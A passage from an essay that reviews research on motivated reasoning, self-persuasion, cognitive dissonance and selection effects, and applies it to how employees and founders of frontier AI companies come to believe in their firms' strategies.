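The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the weights that people at AI companies use. The formula also leaves out evidence that people never looked for, which in effect gets a weight of zero. Choosing when to stop looking can also help people reach a threshold more often, such as feeling sure enough to stay in a job, even if they weigh everything they read fairly. A fair judge who starts from even odds, reads up to three items of strength 3 and stops as soon as the answer reaches 75% will finish at 75% about 59% of the time. A judge who always reads all three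 will finish at 75% or higher only half the time. The average belief is 50% in both cases, because the first judge's unfavourable verdicts are more severe.

### What a comfortable belief is worth

In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that people trade accuracy for comfort, usually without noticing, even though mistaken beliefs lead to bad decisions. In their account, people hold some beliefs partly because those beliefs support hope, moral self-esteem or a sense of belonging. An engineer who thinks her employer makes the world safer can feel good about her work and get along with her colleagues.

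A much simplified version of the trade is that people tend to distort a belief when

*V* > *p* × *L* + *E*

Here *V* is what the comfortable belief is worth to the person who holds it, *p* is the chance that their being wrong changes what happens, *L* is what they lose if it does, and *E* is the effort of explaining away the evidence. Someone who wants to believe their brakes are fine has a large *p* and will soon find out if they are wrong. The engineer's *p* is tiny, because if she changed her mind and resigned, her company would hire someone else and the risk from AI would hardly change. Suppose she values her own survival at $10 million and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that her error determines whether she lives or dies. Her expected loss from the error is then $100, which is small compared with the value of an easy conscience.

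This calculation counts only her own losses. If she cares about everyone else nearly as much as herself, *L* becomes enormous and accuracy matters a great deal to her even when *p* is small. Sincere altruists should therefore distort their judgment less, provided that they feel the size of the loss and don't merely agree that it is large. The chief executive's *p* is much larger than the engineer's, because his beliefs affect what the company does. But his *V* is larger too, since he has billions of dollars and his reputation as a careful builder at stake, so the theory does not predict which of the two will be more biased. Fear of dying in a disaster gives a leader a reason to get the answer right only to the extent that his answer changes whether the disaster happens, so his personal exposure is less reassuring than it first seems.

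*E* depends on how clear the evidence is. Explaining away the forecasts of Exxon's scientists would have taken real effort, but a supporter of an AI company can reach a comfortable answer without contradicting any measurement. There is probably less distortion on narrower questions, such as whether a model passed a particular safety test.

In *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, Bénabou and Tirole argue that people invest more in beliefs about who they are when information is scarce, and when they have more wealth or a longer career tied to the belief. On this view, the engineer's attachment to the strategy should grow with her years at the company. In his prize lecture *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (2021), Bénabou says that motivated beliefs resist evidence but respond to what people stand to gain or lose, which helps to distinguish them from errors people make regardless of the stakes. He has also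 modelled how members of a group can share in denial.

### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Supporters of AI companies mostly chose their side, so comparing them with the companies' critics can't show what the stake did. Experimenters get round this by assigning sides at random. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published the best-known experiment of this kind, which used material from a real Texas case and had a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000. Two players, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. They then had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each player $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's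 award of $30,560 applied. The result determined their real pay, at $1 for every $10,000.

Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. The others learned them just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and guessed the award. When negotiations began, everyone had the same information and the same reasons to bargain hard. Yet 28% of the pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' in the first group, while the gap in the second was about $7,000 and must have been chance, since those players guessed before they knew their side. According to Autor, the researchers had expected that people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate.

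The true effect is probably smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with players at computers. Again, pairs who knew their roles first settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and in a statistical comparison the new data favoured no effect over an effect. The researchers still count the replication as a success, because the result went in the same direction and the way players weighted the legal arguments for their own side fully accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the figures of 28% and 6%.

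*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit to test a way of reducing the bias. Forty-nine pairs of business students negotiated, and in 23 of the pairs the players were first asked to list the weaknesses of their own case. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the rest, and the gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's ruling fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Players also read in their instructions that the ruling often disappoints both sides, so some may have lowered their guesses because they could tell what the experimenters wanted. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune. If this carries over to AI companies, knowing about motivated reasoning does little to protect an employee from it, and writing out the case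 that their own employer makes things worse would help more.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had people advise a client on which of two investments to choose, and paid them a commission that depended on their recommendation. Some advisers learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, and others only after they had privately evaluated them. Those who learned about it first were more likely to give biased advice. Over 2,000 people took part, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*.

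The timing helps to separate motivated reasoning from cynicism. Advisers who are willing to lie for money can do it whenever they learn of the commission. If those who learn early are more biased, some of them must have needed to persuade themselves first. Gneezy and colleagues found that early knowledge did change what advisers believed about the investments and which one they preferred. The bias persisted when advisers had only a thin justification for the recommendation that paid them, and disappeared when the researchers removed every justification. In Carnegie Mellon University's report on the study, Saccardo suggests that firms could delay telling advisers about commissions and leave less room for judgement. An AI company could not easily do the same, because a researcher deciding whether to accept its argument for building AI usually knows roughly what the company pays.

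### Paying people to be accurate

If a bias is deliberate, people should drop it when they earn more by being accurate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this prediction in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five difficult sets of accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing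 justice, and they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

In the second experiment, 112 people played the buyer of a company, its seller, or an adviser to one of them. All of them read the same file. The advisers reported to their clients and also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They knew they would earn $3 more if that estimate came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors. The professors' figure was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the professors. The sellers' advisers also underestimated their bias.

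These advisers knew that their role might have affected them, but were badly wrong about how much. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and only 25% were. An AI executive who says "of course I'm biased, and I've allowed for it" may well have allowed for too little. The same three researchers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier used the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can drift into such a position without noticing (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*).

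The size of the financial incentive made no clear difference. In the second experiment, advisers' private estimates were about equally biased whether they earned a flat fee, earned more when their client did well, or hoped for more work from the client. In the third, getting to know the client personally made no significant difference. With only 56 advisers in each experiment, split between two sides and three conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the result counts against the idea that bias grows in proportion to money. An Anthropic researcher with $44 million in shares need not be much more biased than one with $1 million, and a researcher with no shares may still be biased because she works there and wants the company to do well.

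There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI companies. A $3 bonus is a weak reason to be accurate, and nobody in the experiments risked prosecution or disgrace. The advisers had also argued for their client before they gave their private estimate, so arguing may have caused part of the bias. The timing of an effort to be accurate may also matter. Kunda reports experiments by Tetlock in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements reasoned better, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. An employee who resolves to examine the company's strategy honestly after five years there may therefore be too late to undo the bias.

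### When the motive has gone

Even without a stake, a person who has taken a side may go on seeing the evidence from that side. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine that they were interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case, and to spend 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side. The students then predicted how a real court had ruled on the same evidence. A correct answer earned them €5 on top of their €12 fee, so favouring their side could only cost them money. Yet students on the prosecution side predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those on the defence side, and their average estimate of the chance that the man was guilty was 16 points higher.

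Engel and Glöckner attribute this to a need for coherence. People turn mixed evidence into a single story, then give less weight to whatever does not fit. A wish may influence which story they start with, but the story can last without it. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias can outlast any motive to distort.

If someone who has left an AI company or sold their shares still defends its strategy, that is weaker evidence of an unbiased view than it seems, because they may have kept the story they formed while they had a stake. Some coherence effects fade, however, so a former employee's opinion a year after leaving should be more informative than their opinion in the first week. Someone who leaves and turns against the strategy has overcome both the motive and the habit of defending it, but may now be loyal to a new side.

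### Fair reasoners who look biased

Many of the classic studies have a serious weakness. People with different starting beliefs can react differently to the same evidence without any of them being biased. In the 1970s psychologists used this point to attack most of the research on motivated reasoning, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand revived it in 2020 for studies of political belief. If Democrats and Republicans respond differently to a report, the cause may be party loyalty, or it may be the different beliefs they held before reading it.

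Suppose a study concludes that a certain AI company makes the world more dangerous. Two readers both think that 70% of such studies are sound and reach the right conclusion, and that the other 30% are no better than a coin toss. One starts out 90% sure that the company makes the world safer, and the other only 10% sure. After reading the conclusion, the first should think there is a 32% chance that this study is sound, and the second an 81% chance. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, as the readers of the death penalty studies did.

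Both readers should still change their odds by the same factor. The study's result is 5.7 times as likely if the company is dangerous as if it isn't, so the first reader should fall from 90% to about 61%. But a researcher who knows only people's starting beliefs and how far they moved can't tell justified distrust of the study from wishful thinking. Suppose the first reader had learned from experience that only 20% of studies from that source are sound. The result would then be just 1.5 times as likely if the company is dangerous as if it isn't. In the formula for a biased judge, this reader would seem to give the unwelcome study a weight of about a quarter. The political scientist Andrew Little has shown more generally that for a common kind of motivated reasoner, there is a fair reasoner with different starting beliefs who would respond to new information in exactly the same way.

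A researcher can answer the objection by assigning the motive at random and keeping the evidence the same. The lawsuit experiment randomly assigned who played the motorcyclist, so plaintiffs and defendants began, on average, with the same beliefs and the same trust in the witnesses. The advisers who valued a company, the interns in Bonn and the people with the saliva strips were also randomly assigned to their groups, so their starting beliefs cannot explain the differences between the groups, although it remains unclear whether a motive or a need for coherence influenced the interns. The death penalty experiment cannot rule out starting beliefs, because its participants arrived with their opinions.

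A good comparison group can help where random assignment is impossible. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who had presumably heard much the same things about caffeine. Different prior beliefs would not easily produce this pattern.

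Nobody has given people shares in Anthropic at random and compared their views of its strategy with the views of people who received none. Comparing employees with outsiders doesn't isolate the effect of a stake, because the two groups also differ in what they believed before the employees joined and in what they have seen since. An employee who trusts the company's internal safety tests more than an outsider does may be protecting a stake, or may have watched the tests being run.

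## How arguing a case persuades the person who argues it

Some people at an AI company have to defend its strategy to investors, job candidates and officials, and some of them may not believe in it when they start. The cynical executive imagined earlier, for example, privately thinks that one more company makes the race worse. To pitch well, the executive collects examples of rivals copying the company's safety practices and works out replies to the usual objections. The job doesn't require as much work on the opposite case. After a year the executive may know a dozen good reasons to think the company helps and only two or three to think it does harm.

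People who forget how one-sided their search for arguments was, or who allow too little for it, will read too much into that list and start to find their own pitch convincing. If this effect is strong, few people who have been pitching for years will still be cynics, and their sincerity now is weak evidence of what they believed at the start.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that believing one's own pitch might be useful. He and the psychologist William von Hippel later argued, in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away, have to think harder, and face worse retribution if caught. People who believe the false story largely avoid these problems. They can also show more confidence than the facts justify, which brings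 social advantages.

Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception*, disputes von Hippel and Trivers's theory. He thinks the biases are by-products of other habits, such as thinking well of ourselves and looking for support for what we already believe. On his view, the executive comes to believe the pitch as a side effect of preparing it, and the belief need not make the pitch more persuasive. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore whether listeners find self-deceivers credible. They also note that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think.

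Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the core idea but says psychologists apply it too freely. He thinks self-deception requires an audience to fool and two representations of the same fact in one mind, one accurate and one not. Optimism that only serves to motivate oneself doesn't qualify. If a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth trying, a person needs only to be willing to act on those odds, and gains nothing by believing that the chance is 70%. This distinction matters for judging an executive, whose old doubts might resurface if the accurate representation still exists, but can't if there is only one biased belief.

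### Before the pitch begins

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to persuade someone. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and divided them into groups of four. They told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two and could win money for accuracy.

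Since two people in every four are in the top two, the average estimate should have been 50%. People who knew nothing about the meetings said 57.8% on average, and those who expected to persuade an employer said 62.0%. That difference stops being statistically significant if one person who answered 5% is left out. But when the researchers repeated this part with 400 new people, the gap was larger, with averages of 54.4% for those who knew nothing about the meetings and 60.8% for those who expected to persuade an employer.

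The extra confidence also helped people persuade the employers. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each person a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points, even though people could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Roughly half of this effect came from the number they stated and half from how they came across.

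These results support von Hippel and Trivers, but they don't meet Pinker's stricter condition. People could lose money by overrating themselves in private, so if they still had an accurate estimate in mind, they didn't use it. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overrated their performance when they expected to persuade others, and that those who could look for information about how they had done searched in ways that tended to turn up good news.

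### Debaters who do not choose their side

Belief in a company's strategy is a view about the world, so debaters' beliefs about their motions are a closer comparison than people's beliefs about their own test scores. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round the organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed.

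Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the chance that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area brought the UK more disadvantages than advantages. If true, this would help the side proposing the motion. The debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill.

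These estimates affected each debater's chance of winning a prize. If a debater gave a statement a probability *p*, the chance of winning was 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the statement was true and 1 − *p*² if it was false. Someone who said 70% had a 91% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, people have the best chance of winning when they report what they really think.

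At the start of the tournament, the two sides had given the same answers on the facts, on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side had the stronger case. The debaters knew that their sides had been assigned at random, so they had no reason to treat the assignment as evidence about the truth.

An hour of debate did not clearly bring the two sides closer. Afterward they differed by about 5 points on the facts and about 8 on the strength of the case, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had listened to each other, since they could now name a quarter more arguments for the other side. At two of the tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again the next day and found that about 80% of the post-debate gap remained. They had no way to contact the debaters later to see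 how long it lasted.

The effect was also hard to prevent. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Debaters with more years of experience showed less than half as much bias about the facts as the others, but just as much about the strength of the case. The judges, who had debated a lot themselves, predicted the bias and overestimated it on the facts. Experienced debaters therefore probably know about the bias and have it anyway. The effect on behaviour was weaker. When debaters divided real money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, their side made no clear difference to the split before the debate and only a small one afterwards.

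One-sided preparation partly explains the gaps. Debaters could think of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 14% of the gap on the facts and 44% of the gap on the strength of the case. The gaps were about a fifth as large as the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. The laboratory figures may be too high, because journals prefer striking results and researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed.

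### Mock lawyers

Engel and Glöckner found that the student interns in the theft case discounted evidence against their side, and that differences in which evidence they looked up did not explain their bias. Before seeing the case, the students had rated how convincing similar facts were in harmless settings, for example whether a witness who was 95% sure had really seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After preparing the prosecution's argument, they rated the facts that favoured the accused man 125 points lower on a 1,000-point scale, but the facts against him only 10 points higher. An executive might similarly come to find critics' arguments weak while gaining little new faith in the company's own.

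A second experiment, with 92 students, raised the reward for correctly predicting the verdict from €5 to €100. Only one student in ten could receive the money, however, so a correct prediction was worth about €10 on average, only double the earlier amount. The interns for the prosecution predicted a conviction 56% of the time and those for the defence 40%, about the same gap as before. In both experiments the slower half of the students showed no significant bias. Thinking for longer may have removed the bias, or unbiased students may have found the decision harder and so taken longer.

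Some evidence from real markets also suggests that people come to believe what they argue for. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earn commission on. Around the 2008 financial crisis, people who worked in sales at mortgage providers also did worse with their own property than other people. Cynics would have kept their own money out of these investments. But the salespeople may have taken those jobs because they were already optimistic. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the debaters.

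### Cognitive dissonance

People may also come to believe in their work without arguing for it. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they do, and that they often relieve it by changing what they think. An engineer who believes that AI is dangerous but works to make it more capable could resolve the conflict by resigning, or by deciding that her company makes AI safer.

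In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who got nothing, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger thought $20 was enough to justify a lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 needed to believe they had partly meant it. If he was right, high pay could keep a cynic from becoming a believer. An engineer with $10 million in shares can tell herself she is there for the money, but this won't do much to keep her from becoming a believer if she joined to make AI safe and would be ashamed of that answer.

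The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model of dangerous jobs on this idea in 1982. They assumed that people care about how their beliefs make them feel, have some control over those beliefs, and tend to keep them once adopted. Workers in the model know that a job is dangerous when they take it, but then play down the danger to avoid fear. At first this does no harm, because they can do nothing about the danger. Later, safety equipment becomes available, and the workers who have convinced themselves they are safe don't buy it.

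In a simplified version, *q* is the true chance of an accident, *C* is what an accident costs the worker, *s* is the price of equipment that prevents it, and *F* is the cost of living with a fully realistic fear. Fear shrinks in proportion to the risk the worker believes in. Workers will buy the equipment if they believe the risk is at least *s*/*C*, so they do best either to believe exactly that and buy it, or to believe that there is no risk at all. They will choose to believe there is no risk when

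*qC* < *s* + *F* × *s*/(*qC*)

Suppose an accident would cost a worker $100,000 and has a 2% chance of happening, and equipment that prevents it costs $1,000. The equipment is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $2,000. Workers will buy it if they think the risk is at least 1%, but believing that means living with half of the realistic fear. If *F*, the dollar value of the full fear, is more than $2,000, they are better off thinking that the job is safe and going without the equipment. Even the workers who buy it believe the risk is only 1%, half the true figure. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring such equipment could leave workers better off.

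An engineer who joined an AI company in 2021 believing that it reduced the risk from AI could get into the same position. Her belief affected few decisions then, because the models were weak. By 2026 she may have to decide whether to support a pause in training, and she still has the belief that made her comfortable five years earlier.

The evidence for cognitive dissonance has become weaker. In the usual test, psychologists ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, reminding some that they are free to refuse and instructing the others to write it. If dissonance changes minds, people who feel free to refuse should change theirs more, because they have no excuse for what they wrote. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large difference, but had only ten people in each group. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive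 Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and found that freedom to refuse made no significant difference. But people who argued against their own opinion did become less hostile to the other view than people who wrote a neutral essay.

Critics replied that even the people under instruction had felt moderately free to refuse, so they might have felt some dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that the corresponding group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies that researchers had counted as support for the theory. They also list about 100 earlier experiments of this type, most with fewer than 20 people in each group. They do not claim to have disproved the theory, since other kinds of experiment might still support it.

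Writing the essays changed people's attitudes, whether or not dissonance was the cause. Thinking up arguments may have been enough, and it explained part of the change among the debaters. There is therefore better evidence that executives persuade themselves by pitching than that engineers do so merely by building.

### Executives and engineers

If two people at an AI company have the same stake and the same information, the one who pitches the strategy more often should be surer of it. The difference should be largest on the specific claims that person argues for. Amodei argues in public both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should build it, so self-persuasion should have made him surer of both. Facing hostile questions every week does not necessarily protect an executive from self-persuasion, since the debaters' views stayed apart after an hour of hearing the other side.

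The size of the effect over a career is harder to predict. Fifteen minutes of preparation moved the two sides about 7 points apart, but that result can't simply be scaled up to five years of work, because the effect may level off quickly. It may also fade between pitches, though it would have little time to fade in someone who pitches daily. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open the effect of long-lasting roles.

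Engineers also argue for their company. They interview candidates and defend their jobs to worried friends, and Amodei has asked new recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. But many engineers can go for weeks without having to defend the company, so they have probably kept more of the doubts they had when they joined.

The experiments in this section used students, debaters and other volunteers, so their results may not hold at AI companies. A company could test whether they do by choosing at random which employees speak at recruiting events. It could then ask all staff to bet on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a rival will adopt one of the company's safety practices within a year, and compare the speakers' bets with everyone else's.

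## How selection fills a firm with believers

A company can be full of people who support its strategy even if nobody there has ever changed their mind. Supporters are more likely than opponents to apply, to get an offer and to stay. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021 because she already accepted its argument did not come to that belief through motivated reasoning. But if the company hires mainly people like her, the average view of its staff can be badly wrong even if each of them thought about the question honestly.

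### A thousand researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers each estimate the net value of building advanced AI, on a scale where positive numbers mean that it does more good than harm. The true value is −1, so building it is a mistake. The researchers are honest and equally well informed, but the evidence is hard to read. Their estimates form a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between −2 and 0. Overestimates are as common as underestimates, and the average estimate is right.

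Joining a company that builds AI means giving up other work, so suppose researchers do it only if their estimate is above +1. That is two standard deviations above the true value, and about 2.3% of a bell curve lies that far out, so about 23 researchers join. Their average estimate is

average = μ + σ × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*))

Here μ is the true value, σ is the standard deviation, and *z* is the number of standard deviations from the true value to the threshold. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the share of people whose estimates exceed the threshold. The result is −1 + 0.054/0.0228, or about +1.4. The 977 who stay out have an average estimate of −1.06, close to the true value of −1.

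The example involves no money, but someone who interviewed the 23 enthusiasts inside the company and the sceptical profession outside it might wrongly conclude that money had corrupted the 23.

The 23 could also mislead themselves. Everyone they work with has looked at the question carefully and agrees that the project is worthwhile, which feels like confirmation. It is worth very little, because their colleagues would agree whatever the truth was:

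| True value of building AI | Researchers who join | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | +1.4 |
| 0 | 159 | +1.5 |
| +1 | 500 | +1.8 |

The true value has little effect on the average opinion inside the company but a large effect on how many people join. An employee who wants to learn from other people's judgement should therefore ask how many qualified people considered joining and decided against it. She may rarely meet them, because they work elsewhere.

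The effect is stronger when honest estimates vary more widely. If their standard deviation were 0.5, the threshold would be four standard deviations above the true value, and probably none of the 1,000 would join. Selection should therefore skew opinion most on questions whose answers nobody can measure, such as whether a particular company lowers the total risk from AI, and much less on whether a model passed a certain test.

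### One founder is enough

A company needs many employees, but one determined person can be enough to start it. Suppose 100 people have the skills and contacts to found a frontier AI company, and each would do so if their estimate were above +1. If the true value is still −1, each has a 2.3% chance of making an error that large. The chance that none does is 0.977^100, or about 10%. So there is about a 90% chance that at least one founds the company, although nearly all of the 100 would decline.

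Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, each person acts if their estimate of the action's value is above zero. If the true value is −1, a group of about four people has a 50% chance that someone wrongly acts. They stress that the curse requires neither selfishness nor biased estimates. A large group's average estimate tends to be close to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to be too high, and the highest one determines whether anyone acts. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence, make a similar point about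 who founds AI companies.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases closely resembles the AI companies' argument. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have made the same decision. When war broke out he feared that the Germans were building a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

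People who know about the curse can allow for it. Before acting, they should estimate what the project is probably worth, assuming that they are the most optimistic of everyone who could do it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high someone's initial estimate should be before they act, for people who have no prior reason to expect a good or bad project and whose errors are as large as the differences between projects. Someone acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. On the same assumptions, it is about 2.5 for 100 people. If all 100 used that threshold, the chance that somebody would start the harmful project would fall from 90% to about 2%. A project with a true value of +1 would still almost certainly go ahead, because at least one of the 100 would be likely to estimate its value above 2.5.

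*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rational person can correct for the curse, and criticises people who treat it as a flaw that afflicts anyone who acts alone. Strictly, then, a founder like the one in the example makes an error by taking their own estimate at face value. The error is easy to make, because the founder could check every step of their argument and find nothing wrong. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation needed to correct for the curse.

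The curse is also a poor guide to whether acting alone is good in general. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that the curse may even have done good on balance by offsetting too much deference. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not.

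Two of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. It assumes that people's errors are independent, but potential founders of AI companies read the same papers and talk to each other. If 100 of them were equivalent to only 10 independent judges because of their shared views, the chance that at least one would act would be about 21%. The model also assumes that a project has the same value whoever does it, while the companies' strategy depends on the claim that others would build AI less safely. The curse therefore applies best to the first company. A later founder is deciding whether to add one more competitor, and could do so despite being pessimistic about the whole field. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 economic model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

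The most extreme player also has a large role in other models of races. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses rivals who compete through an activity that could kill them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, and all the players choose the same level. Adding players makes this race less reckless, whereas the unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people are able to start a project. More AI companies therefore do not necessarily mean more danger, even if their founders were selected for optimism.

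As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest letting everyone who could undertake a project vote on it, but they note that this excludes people who lack the means only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of frontier AI companies on whether to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who chose not to start such a company because they thought AI was too dangerous.

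### Why people overrate the path they choose

Founders and recruits choose among several career options, which produces a second kind of optimism. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that people who pick the action they think most likely to succeed tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated.

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the danger from AI and could work at a frontier company, at a university, in government or for a campaign to pause AI. Each path has a 30% chance of doing some good. Her estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She chooses the path with the highest estimate, which will be about 40% on average. Her estimates for the three paths she rejected will average about 27%. So she thinks her choice is much better than the others, when all four are equally good.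 A friend who chose the campaign in the same way will overrate campaigning for the same reason.

This mechanism gives no reason to trust critics of AI companies more than employees, since the critics also chose what to do. It also helps explain why each group finds the other's choice baffling. Van den Steen showed that the same mechanism leads people to credit their own choices for their successes, blame outside factors for their failures, and expect to do better than others. An AI company's staff might therefore credit their own example when a rival adopts a safety practice, but blame market pressure when the rival rushes a release.

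Van den Steen assumes that rational people can start with different beliefs and that each sees no reason to prefer anyone else's. If the researcher instead treated her estimates as noisy measurements, she would expect the highest one to be too high and would lower it. How far selection excuses a believer depends partly on whether she had good reason to trust her initial beliefs.

### Schneider's cycle

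Neither calculation includes an employer, but companies also decide whom to hire and give people reasons to leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations grow more uniform through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them. The organisation then hires those who resemble its existing members, and Schneider used "selection" for this step only. People who turn out not to fit leave. In his account, an organisation's character comes largely from the people in it, so its founders can influence it long after they have gone.

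The effects of the three steps multiply, so mild preferences at each one can have a large effect even if no manager demands loyalty. In the first example, 16% of the 1,000 researchers thought building AI had a positive value. Suppose these supporters are twice as likely as opponents to apply to an AI company, twice as likely to get an offer if they apply, and twice as likely to stay for five years if they join. The odds that an employee is a supporter are then eight times the odds in the profession, and about 60% of the staff are supporters. If supporters are three times as likely to pass each step, the figure is 84%.

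Psychologists have mostly tested Schneider's theory on personality. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers' personalities differed by organisation even after the researchers accounted for industry, so the differences were not only between industries such as banking and health care. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found that people resembled each other within occupations as well as within organisations. Some of the agreement at an AI company may therefore come from hiring machine-learning researchers, who might think alike wherever they worked.

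Evidence that organisations differ gives the theory less support than it seems to, because two firms can have different averages even if the people inside each one vary widely, as Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) note in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*. Earlier studies had looked at each organisation only once, so they could not show it becoming more uniform. Oh and colleagues collected data at several points in time and found that people within each firm became more alike and firms became more different from each other, to varying degrees. Hiring contributed most to the similarity within firms, especially in how extraverted people were, while attraction contributed most to the differences between firms.

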